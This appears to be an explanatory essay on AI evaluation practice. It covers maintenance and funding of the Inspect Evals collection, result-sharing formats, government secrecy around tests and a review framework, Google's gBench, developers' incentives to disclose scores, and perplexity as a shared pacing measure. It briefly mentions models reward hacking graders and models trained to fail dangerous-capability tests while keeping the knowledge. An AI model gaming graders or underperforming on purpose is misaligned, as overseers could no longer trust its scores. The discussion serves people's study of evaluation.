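To save money, contributors often tested a random sample of questions, spending at most $100 or using 10 to 20 per cent of the data. This makes the check against published scores quite weak. Suppose the published score is 70 per cent, the sample has 100 questions, and the maintainers allow a difference of five points. A perfect copy of the test would fail by chance almost a quarter of the time, and a faulty copy that lowers the model's true score to 65 per cent would pass about half the time.

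Running each question several times removes some of this noise. Abbas and colleagues run 100 questions ten times each, then look for a number of repeats *K* that satisfies

E[*σ*ᵢ²]/*K* ≪ Var(*x̄*).

The left side is the average variance in the model's results on a single question, divided by *K*. The right side is the variance between questions. Suppose these variances are 0.10 and 0.15. With 100 questions and one run each, the standard error is √((0.10 + 0.15)/100), or 5.0 points. Five runs per question reduce it to 4.1 points, but even unlimited runs would leave it at 3.9, so after a few runs it is better to spend the money on more questions.

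In September 2025 Arcadia Impact asked users for feedback and got detailed replies from six people at AISI and two at CAISI. They reported that bugs made some tests crash. Others failed silently, for example because of a badly set up tool or unnoticed reward hacking, in which a model gets credit by exploiting the grader instead of doing the task. Changes to other software the tests relied on could also break them or silently change how they worked.

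If a broken tool silently makes 25 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks impossible, a model that would normally solve 80 per cent of those 25 loses four percentage points. The final score doesn't show the cause, so someone has to read the logs to find it. AISI's *Transect* (2026) presents an open tool for this, which AISI released in October 2026. The tool turns a long record of an agent's work into an interactive report, using language models to classify what happened and letting reviewers check the models' classifications against the original text.

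Users didn't fully trust the tests, so they repeated the checks themselves. This was a failure, because the collection was partly meant to prevent duplicated work, though checking a finished test is probably still quicker than writing one.

Sharing code can also spread a mistake. Abbas and colleagues warn that errors in a widely used collection could affect research everywhere. If CAISI and AISI both run a version of Cybench with the same bug, their results may agree but be wrong.

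Inspect Evals is less open to new contributors than it was in 2024. Generality Labs, the London nonprofit that now maintains it, accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance. Anyone can still read and run the collection, report faults and upload logs as evidence, or add their own tests to a register that links to code they keep elsewhere.

### Who pays for repairs

AISI paid for most of the early maintenance. By September 2025, Arcadia Impact had done about £110,000 of work on the collection. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, had paid for coordinating the volunteers.

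Arcadia Impact then asked AISI for enough money to double its capacity from 1.5 to 3 full-time workers. Instead, budget limits and a new requirement to pay value-added tax out of the contract cut its capacity to 1.2 workers for more than 90 tests. Arcadia Impact calculated that it would have about two-thirds of the engineering time it needed to answer most bug reports within three days.

It therefore asked for $50,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund projects, and raised the full amount. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, contributed $10,000 from a fund he distributes on behalf of other donors. He thought a large funder should be giving the work hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars.

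Economics can explain why the maintainers of a tool used by governments had to ask for donations. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluation infrastructure as a public good, which everyone needs but no single organisation has enough reason to build. Suppose a bug takes ten hours to fix, and 20 organisations each spend three hours working around it. Fixing it would save 60 hours in total, but an organisation that did so alone would spend ten hours to save itself three.

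Promptfoo dealt with this problem by selling extra features to companies, but a government can use tax money. A few full-time engineers cost very little compared with the tests that depend on them. However, British taxpayers bear most of the cost of a tool that foreign governments and private evaluators also use.

### Sharing results as well as code

Even when a test is sound, outsiders can't check a published score unless they know how it was produced. On 22 September, *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026) presented work on this problem by AISI and the EvalEval Coalition. Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and EleutherAI host the coalition, according to its *Introducing Evaluation Cards*.

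The coalition had already created Every Eval Ever, a common format and public database for evaluation results. Its software converts logs from Inspect, HELM and EleutherAI's older harness into the format. By May 2026 the database held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks.

A complete record shows who ran the test, whether they were independent of the developer, how they accessed the model, what settings they used and how to interpret the score. An optional file holds the individual prompts and answers. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that contributors can leave fields blank so that the database doesn't lose useful results.

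One record in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* comes from Arcadia Impact, which ran the agent benchmark GAIA on xAI's Grok 2. The record identifies Arcadia Impact as a third party and includes the version of Inspect it used, 0.3.87. The score is 0.03846, which matches one right answer out of 26. If the run had only 26 questions, the model's true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 20 per cent.

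The format also helps people avoid comparing different measures with the same name. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. The formula is

perplexity = e^(*L*/*N*),

where *L* is the model's total prediction error and *N* is the length of the text. Some programs measure the length in tokens and others in words. On the same text, with the same *L*, Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 by tokens and 8.79 by words. Suppose a developer compresses the model and gets 5.60 by tokens. Anyone who compared this with 8.79 would think compression had greatly improved the model, when it had actually made it slightly worse.

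Batzner and colleagues used the format to compare Stanford's official HELM results with their own reruns of three models on 14 benchmarks. The results on one benchmark couldn't be compared because the rows of the source data had changed order, so the two runs used different examples. On another, the official answers from Pythia, a family of open models, were blank and scored zero, while the new answers contained text and scored a few marks. The researchers could see these differences only because they had the individual answers.

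Most records are much less complete. In 98 per cent of results, the contributor left out the service that ran the model or marked it as unknown, even though the same model can score differently on different services.

| What is public | What an outsider can verify | What the outsider still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The code of a test in Inspect Evals | The prompts, tools and scoring rules | Whether a published score came from that version |
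| A full Inspect log | What the model did on each task and whether the scorer was right | Whether another run would give the same result |
| An Every Eval Ever record | Who ran the test and, if they filled in the fields, how | Why two scores differ, if settings or answers are missing |

Shared results could also save money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning the tests already in the database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

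### What AISI keeps private

AISI keeps some of the questions it runs on Inspect private. In 2024 it used more than 600 private, expert-written questions to test five models' knowledge of chemistry and biology that could help someone cause harm, according to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*. Outsiders can study the method without seeing the questions because AISI has described how it writes such questions, which typically call for answers of 100 to 400 words, and how it grades the answers largely automatically.

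The Canadian government's AI safety institute recommends what it calls "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold material on cyberattacks, ways around a model's safeguards, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) gives two reasons: the material could help people do harm, and it could end up in models' training data.

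These reasons justify different amounts of secrecy. If contamination is the only concern, an evaluator can publish the questions after it has finished using them, as in the proposed LLM Olympiad. But a question that reveals a useful step in making a weapon will be just as dangerous after the evaluation, which justifies keeping it secret for longer.

Tests for dangerous abilities can also give developers an incentive to cheat by lowering their scores. A developer wants a high score on a mathematics benchmark but may prefer a low one on a test of knowledge about biological weapons, because a model that appears harmless is easier to release. If the developer had the questions, it could train the model to refuse or fail those questions without removing the underlying knowledge.

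AISI, like Epoch AI, may have to send its questions to a developer's servers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that researchers have focused on protecting developers' secrets and neglected those of evaluators. It argues that an evaluation's independence and results are hard to fully trust unless both are protected.

As with FrontierMath, outsiders can't correct the answer key. They also can't read the logs, because the logs would reveal the questions. They therefore have to trust AISI's scores, even if they have read all of Inspect's code.

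### A framework nobody outside could read

In early August 2026 the White House introduced a voluntary framework for reviewing certain advanced models before release, but described it only in general terms. On 7 August Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis for the framework. It sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

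The government first responded with 132 pages, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). On 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found in response to a narrower version of the request, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

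*White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes an index that the government had to provide, which identifies the withheld records. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, and another record is a seven-page draft executive order. The other 28 are emails and a letter telling AI companies which "trusted partners" may use a model before its release.

The government argued that disclosing the classified material could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a law on sharing cybersecurity information, the confidentiality of companies' customer lists, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these arguments.

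Some of this secrecy may be justified. A framework could reveal which attacks officials fear most, or a threshold that a developer could deliberately stay just below. But the case for hiding rules is weaker than the case for hiding test questions. A developer can't cheat on a test by knowing that its model has to take one, how long the review will last or how to appeal. The government still maintained that it couldn't separate out any part of the framework for release.

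### How a developer can prepare

A developer that expects AISI to test its model can install Inspect months earlier and use it to check that the model calls tools correctly, run the public cyber tests and read the logs of failures. If the model gives up whenever a command returns an error, the developer can fix this during training, which would also benefit users. A small developer can use the same software as a large one, though it may not be able to afford as many runs.

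It can also find out what evaluators consider good practice. AISI belongs to an international network with nine other members, including the United States. In July 2026 the network completed *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), which advises evaluators on choosing benchmarks, making results comparable and getting the best performance out of a model. In October, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AISI, 2026) set out the practices AISI considers most urgent for developers. AISI said it was not trying to make them mandatory.

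Developers might tune their models to Inspect, as some tuned theirs to the separator tokens in EleutherAI's harness. Keeping questions secret wouldn't fully prevent this, because AISI runs those questions on Inspect too. An evaluator could check for such tuning by running part of the test with an unfamiliar solver and seeing whether the scores change.

Preparing for the American review depends much more on whom a developer knows. Stan (2026) argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the rules, and reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Suppose a large company and a start-up both plan to release a model in March. If the large company knows that a review takes six weeks, it can submit its model in January. The start-up may not learn about the review until it is too late to launch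 on time.

Some open-weight developers may not need to prepare. Allen writes that the framework applies to certain models whose developers don't release their code, which could exempt many open models. But a developer can't confirm an exemption without the framework's text, and the exemption could later change without public notice.

The choice of trusted partners also affects competition, because a company that gets a model before its rivals can test it, build products around it and fix its own security holes first. The government has withheld the list, so companies left off it can't easily tell who has this advantage or challenge the choice.

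American developers can still use Inspect and the international guidance to test their models thoroughly, but they can't learn from either whether the White House will want to review a model or what result would satisfy it.

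## gBench and what developers gain or lose by opening their tests

Developers also decide how much of their testing outsiders may see. In late November 2026 Google released gBench, a harness for open-weight models, and OpenAI published internal figures on how well its models predict text. Both releases are useful to outsiders and may also help the companies behind them.

### What gBench does

gBench comes with 86 evaluation suites, which are sets of tests ready to run. Yang (2026), in *谷歌开源 AI 评测框架 gBench，开箱即用 86 套评估套件*, a report on the Chinese news site DoNews, explains that Google built it to evaluate open models such as its own Gemma. It can test models that handle only text and models that also take images, and it includes benchmarks for agents. The code and documentation are on GitHub under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial reuse.

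The user installs gBench as a Python package and gives it the address of a running model that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, which many programs support. So far Google has confirmed that gBench works with vLLM and Ollama, two popular programs for running open-weight models. In principle it could also test a closed model that accepts the same format. But gBench can use only what the program hosting the model sends back. For example, it can't compare the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D, as the original MMLU code did, unless the program reports them.

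gBench also checks the chat template, the pattern of markers that shows a model where the user's message ends and its own reply should begin. Each family of models learns its own pattern in training. Someone who runs Gemma with the wrong template may get rambling or empty answers and conclude that Gemma is a bad model.

gBench has smoke tests to catch such mistakes early. These are short runs that check whether the model is connected properly and can answer at all. If each of the 86 suites had 500 questions and each answer took two seconds, the full run would take about 24 hours, while a smoke test of 20 questions would take 40 seconds.

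Yang writes that gBench lets people compare models by one standard without piecing together their own scripts. EleutherAI's harness had the same purpose in 2020, and gBench has some of the same limits. The tests run on users' machines, so anyone can read the questions and any developer can train on them. Users also produce the scores, so a published gBench score is only as trustworthy as the person who ran the test. And gBench doesn't show how Google tests its closed Gemini models before release.

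It is too early to know whether gBench will improve any model. By 5 December it had been public for less than two weeks.

### What three developers have opened

OpenAI has published some of the tests its researchers built for leading models. In November 2025, its *Frontier Evals* GitHub repository, which is separate from the 2023 Evals collection, held the code for PaperBench and SWE-Lancer. PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of AI research papers, and SWE-Lancer consists of programming jobs that companies had paid freelancers to do. OpenAI released some of the SWE-Lancer tasks and kept the rest private.

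Anthropic's best-known release is Petri, an open-source tool from October 2025 that tests models for bad behaviour, such as deceiving users. One model plays the users and tools in a made-up situation, the tested model responds, and another model scores the conversation. Google's main release is gBench.

| | OpenAI (Frontier Evals) | Anthropic (Petri) | Google (gBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | Open | Open | Open |
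| Questions | Partly open | Open | Open |
| Graders | Open | Open | Open |
| Raw outputs of the developer's own runs | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Mostly closed |
| Other internal tests | Mostly closed | Mostly closed | Mostly closed |

All three have published software that others can run, but they keep most records of their own runs private. Outsiders can therefore repeat a test on a released model, but they often can't tell why their score differs from the developer's. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) complains that developers publish agent scores with very little information about the harness, prompts and tools. In one week of September 2026, the published scores suggested that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 was the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, but Marie thought the reality was more complicated.

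Independent testers see more, but they can't freely publish what they find. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Under the contract excerpts OpenAI released, the outputs of unreleased models and anything testers make from them are confidential. One excerpt exempts results from publicly available versions and ends confidentiality for most other information after two years, unless it is a trade secret.

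METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have all published reports after OpenAI reviewed them. OpenAI says it checks the reports for confidentiality and accuracy, but readers can't see what the review removed. The company also says it never makes payment depend on the results.

### Why developers open tests

Some developers hope that outsiders will find mistakes, as OpenAI said when it offered GPT-4 access for tests in 2023. Outsiders can find mistakes in a developer's methods as well as its models. Before releasing its open-weight gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained them to be as dangerous as it could, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. It then showed outside assessors its methods and results, and changed the training process in response to their comments. This review improved the test before the models were released, though the help wasn't necessarily free, since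 OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors.

Public code can attract similar help from people the developer doesn't have to hire. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues, 2026) argues that private methods, code and data make evaluations harder for others to check or build on. But someone still has to read the reports and fix the faults, which proved expensive for both Hugging Face and Arcadia Impact.

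gBench is probably meant mainly to make Gemma easier to adopt, though this is an inference. Farabet and Lacombe (2026) announced in *Inside the Gemmaverse* that people had downloaded Gemma models more than a billion times. Google doesn't control how most of those copies run. If a company sets up Gemma badly and gets poor answers, it may switch to another model, so a free tool that finds the fault in a minute helps Google keep that user. The tool also makes it easier to discover that a rival's open model is better, but a developer that expects to do well may accept that risk.

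Google and OpenAI both say they want credibility. OpenAI wants outside assessments to build trust in its own tests and safeguards. A developer's test is more convincing when the developer's own model could have lost, and Google recently published one in which its model came second. *Introducing the Multimodal Knowledge Agent benchmark* (Doshi and Caine, 2026) presents the test, which evaluates agents on visually complex tasks. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.3 per cent and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 71.9 per cent, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark* (Rijo, 2026).

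The gap is fewer than three of the 200 tasks, and Google treats it as noise in its own report. If the two scores came from separate samples, the margin of error on the difference would be almost nine points. But Claude cost six times as much to run, so Google could narrowly lose on its own test and still give buyers a reason to choose Gemini.

That result also shows how a developer gains influence by writing the test. Google chose visual office work as the skill to measure, and rivals who want a better score now have to work on it. Google has similar influence over Game Arena, a public platform on which models play games against each other. Kelly (2026) announced in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* that the platform would add poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden identities, to chess to test calculated risk and social skill. Kelly calls the platform independent, although Google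 DeepMind created it with Kaggle, which Google owns.

Developers usually say such choices are attempts to measure something important, and they may well be right. I think the choices can benefit developers even when they are sincere. Researchers naturally write tests for skills they have been thinking about, and their own models have often been trained on those skills. Developers can also gain influence through ordinary technical standards, as when Google's harness uses OpenAI's request format.

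### Why they keep tests private

Google says the questions are secret to prevent contamination. Outside testers have usually had to send their questions to the developer, which might then train on them, or ask for the model's weights, which the developer wants to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way to avoid both. The questions and the model are placed in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents its owner can't read, so the testers can't see the weights and Google can't see the questions.

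OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two trials of double-blind evaluation on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. AVERI, an institute that studies AI auditing, used unreleased questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then used its own. OpenMined's software handled the submission, approval and running of the tests.

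The method would have been useful for FrontierMath, whose maintainers relied on a verbal agreement that OpenAI wouldn't train on the problems. But it has only been tried on a small, older model, and the enclave ran on Google's own cloud.

Both companies also give danger as a reason for secrecy. Isaac and colleagues mention cybersecurity tests and tests by governments as cases where confidentiality matters most. OpenAI lets some outside experts test models that answer even harmful requests, and asks biology specialists to try their own scenarios. The outputs of those runs could be dangerous even if the questions were harmless, which is a good reason to withhold some raw outputs, but not a developer's outputs on school mathematics.

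Developers are less open about wanting to hide their plans and weaknesses. If a developer published an internal set of 500 tasks about tax returns, rivals could infer what product to expect, and they could cite a low score in their advertisements. OpenAI has admitted to part of this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the post that released OpenAI's text-prediction figures, its chief scientist Pachocki (2026) states that publishing them "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Pachocki thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage.

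It is also an inference that developers want to deny rivals a training target, but the way they train agents makes it plausible. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and training rewards the successful attempts. This requires a task, a sandbox and an automatic grader, which a good agent benchmark also has. If a developer spends a million dollars building such a benchmark and publishes all of it, a rival can train on it and pay only for the computing power.

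The concern here is that a rival could improve its model by using the test as a training target. This is easy to confuse with contamination, which makes the rival's score misleading. Contamination is no reason to hide a test that a developer has stopped using, so a developer that keeps even harmless retired tests secret probably has a commercial reason.

### Will good results force everyone to publish?

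In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately explained why sellers might reveal their quality even when no law requires it. Suppose many developers know their own scores on a test, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. If nobody publishes, buyers assume each model would score 50, the average. Every developer with more than 50 then gains by publishing. The rest now average 25, so those with more than 25 publish too, and the average of those still silent falls to 12.5. This continues until only the developers with the lowest scores stay silent.

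The argument depends on several assumptions, the first being that publishing doesn't hurt the developer. If it hurts as much as a 10-point drop in buyers' estimate of its score, developers who score below 20 stay silent, because buyers assume a silent developer has the group's average score of 10. Pachocki's remark about competitors shows that publishing can do harm.

Buyers also have to know that a silent developer has a score to hide. Suppose half the developers never ran the test, and nobody outside can tell which half. Let *t* be the score, as a fraction of 100, at which a developer that did run the test doesn't care whether it publishes. It must equal the average quality of all the silent developers, both those that never ran the test and those that scored below *t*:

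*t* = (½ × ½ + ½*t* × ½*t*) / (½ + ½*t*).

This simplifies to *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* is √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Developers that scored below 41 can stay silent because buyers may think they never ran the test.

For an open-weight model, gBench weakens this excuse, because anyone with suitable hardware can run the missing test. But buyers won't expect results for all 86 suites, so a developer can report its best dozen without arousing much suspicion. If two equally good models each ran all 86, about four suites would on average show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5 per cent level by chance. Each developer could advertise the suites that happened to favour its own model.

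Buyers also have to be able to verify what developers publish, and Marie's complaint about missing details suggests that they often can't. A score from an unknown scaffold is hard to compare with other scores, so buyers can't conclude much from a rival's failure to publish a score.

Finally, the argument assumes that every seller wants to look as capable as possible, which isn't true of tests for dangerous abilities.

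These assumptions hold best for a few famous benchmarks. For about 18 months, people would have been suspicious of a developer that released a leading model without a SWE-bench Verified score. The assumptions fail almost completely for internal tests, because buyers can't suspect a developer of withholding results from a test they don't know exists.

### What happens to the skills nobody measures?

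Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for measured work can draw effort away from work that is hard to measure. A school that pays teachers by exam results, for example, may get less teaching of what the exams don't cover. This can happen even if every point gained is a real improvement, whereas under Goodhart's law a score rises without the ability behind it.

Suppose a developer has 100 days to divide between training a model to solve coding puzzles, which a public benchmark measures, and training it to admit uncertainty, which the benchmark doesn't measure. The model's skill at each is 10 times the square root of the days spent on it, so the first days help most. Users care equally about both skills.

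| How much weight buyers give the unmeasured skill | Days on each skill (measured, unmeasured) | Measured skill | Unmeasured skill | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as the measured one | 50, 50 | 71 | 71 | 71 |
| A third as much | 90, 10 | 95 | 32 | 63 |
| None | 100, 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

In the middle row, the benchmark score has risen by 24 points and the developer hasn't cheated. The model has still become less useful.

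The calculation assumes that work on one skill takes time away from the other, but much of AI development doesn't work that way. Pachocki argues that methods for building models mostly draw on intelligence that comes from one process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. A model that predicts better may be better at both coding and admitting uncertainty. Kearns found that scores on some puzzles helped predict scores on others, which also suggests that many abilities improve together.

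Competition for effort is more likely after that first stage, when developers' staff have to decide which kinds of task to train a model for. Rabanser and colleagues found a gap between gains in accuracy and gains in reliability, which the theory would predict if buyers rewarded developers mainly for accuracy. But reliability may also just be harder to improve.

The theory also assumes that buyers reward only what the public test measures. Companies that run their own tests, or switch models after a month of poor results, also give some reward for skills the public test misses. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that rewarding the measured task less can be better. For a buyer, this could mean using a leaderboard to make a shortlist and ignoring small differences near the top. Adding test suites also helps if they cover neglected skills, but 86 tests of similar skills would do little to fix the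 problem.

### Perplexity as a shared measure

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for developers to slow AI progress together, which raised the question of how to measure its pace. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) presents Pachocki's post of 22 November as an answer. Pachocki proposed using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to compare developers and inform shared safety standards.

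If a model gave the successive tokens of an unseen text probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*,

and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. Suppose a text has four tokens, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. They multiply to 0.01, so the log-perplexity is 4.61/4, or 1.15, and the perplexity is 3.16. On average the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among about three equally likely tokens.

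Pachocki reported log-perplexity, which is also called cross-entropy loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the figures. If they use natural logarithms, as is usual, they can be converted as follows:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
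| A model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

OpenAI's figures covered 13 models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

Under the proposal, developers would publish their numbers and also adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This summary comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own curve, "responding in kind".

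This looks like an example of Grossman and Milgrom's argument, since one developer disclosed its results twelve days after another. There was also public pressure, though it came from people worried about safety, not from buyers comparing products. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had, and calls on both Anthropic and Google to publish their figures. Kaplan's stated reason was to collaborate on shared measures, and a single exchange can't show which reason mattered more.

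### Whom would perplexity favour?

OpenAI's version would probably favour OpenAI if used to measure quality. The test text comes from OpenAI's internal code, which its rivals have presumably never seen. Even if OpenAI kept the test passages out of training, its models may have learned the same programmers' habits from other files. Rivals would need the text to run the test, and sharing it would reveal OpenAI's code. Don't Worry About the Vase also notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small.

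The way a model divides text into tokens matters too. O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, warns that equally capable models can report very different figures because their tokenizers, the programs that do the dividing, have vocabularies of different sizes. Suppose two models have the same total prediction error of 200 on a text of 1,000 bytes. The first divides it into 250 tokens and the second into 200:

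| | Tokens | Error per token | Error per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 250 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Second model | 200 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

If developers had agreed to stop at an error of 0.85 per token, the first would have to stop and the second could continue, even though the models predict the text equally well. Measuring error per byte would remove this difference. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase says its curve may not correct for this.

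A limit on perplexity would also favour developers that improve their models in other ways. Kaplan points out that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. According to Pachocki, letting a model reason step by step doesn't lower its perplexity either. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-5.2 scores about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older and far less capable. A developer that stopped just short of the limit could keep making its model stronger through reinforcement learning.

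*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity isn't always the more accurate one. Suppose two models answer two questions, each with two options. The first gives the right answer a probability of 0.51 both times, so it gets both right and has a perplexity of 1.96. The second gives the right answers probabilities of 0.99 and 0.45, so it gets one wrong, but its high confidence on the other brings its perplexity down to 1.50.

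The level of the limit would matter as much as the formula. Leading developers would reach it first, and smaller ones could catch up while the leaders waited. But if the limit were just above what the leaders had already achieved, they would keep selling their best models while everyone else spent money to reach the same point. The limit would not apply to developers that didn't sign.

The figures can still be useful. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after this first stage of training. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, called perplexity a natural measure to track and hoped other companies would publish theirs. Comparing a developer's models with its own earlier ones avoids some of the problems, as long as the text and tokenizer stay the same.

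For a fair comparison between developers, a body that doesn't compete with them would need to choose the text, keep it secret and count errors per byte. That body would also need access to the probabilities that closed models give each token, which developers don't always reveal. An enclave like the one Google tried could let it run the test without seeing the weights or showing anyone the text.
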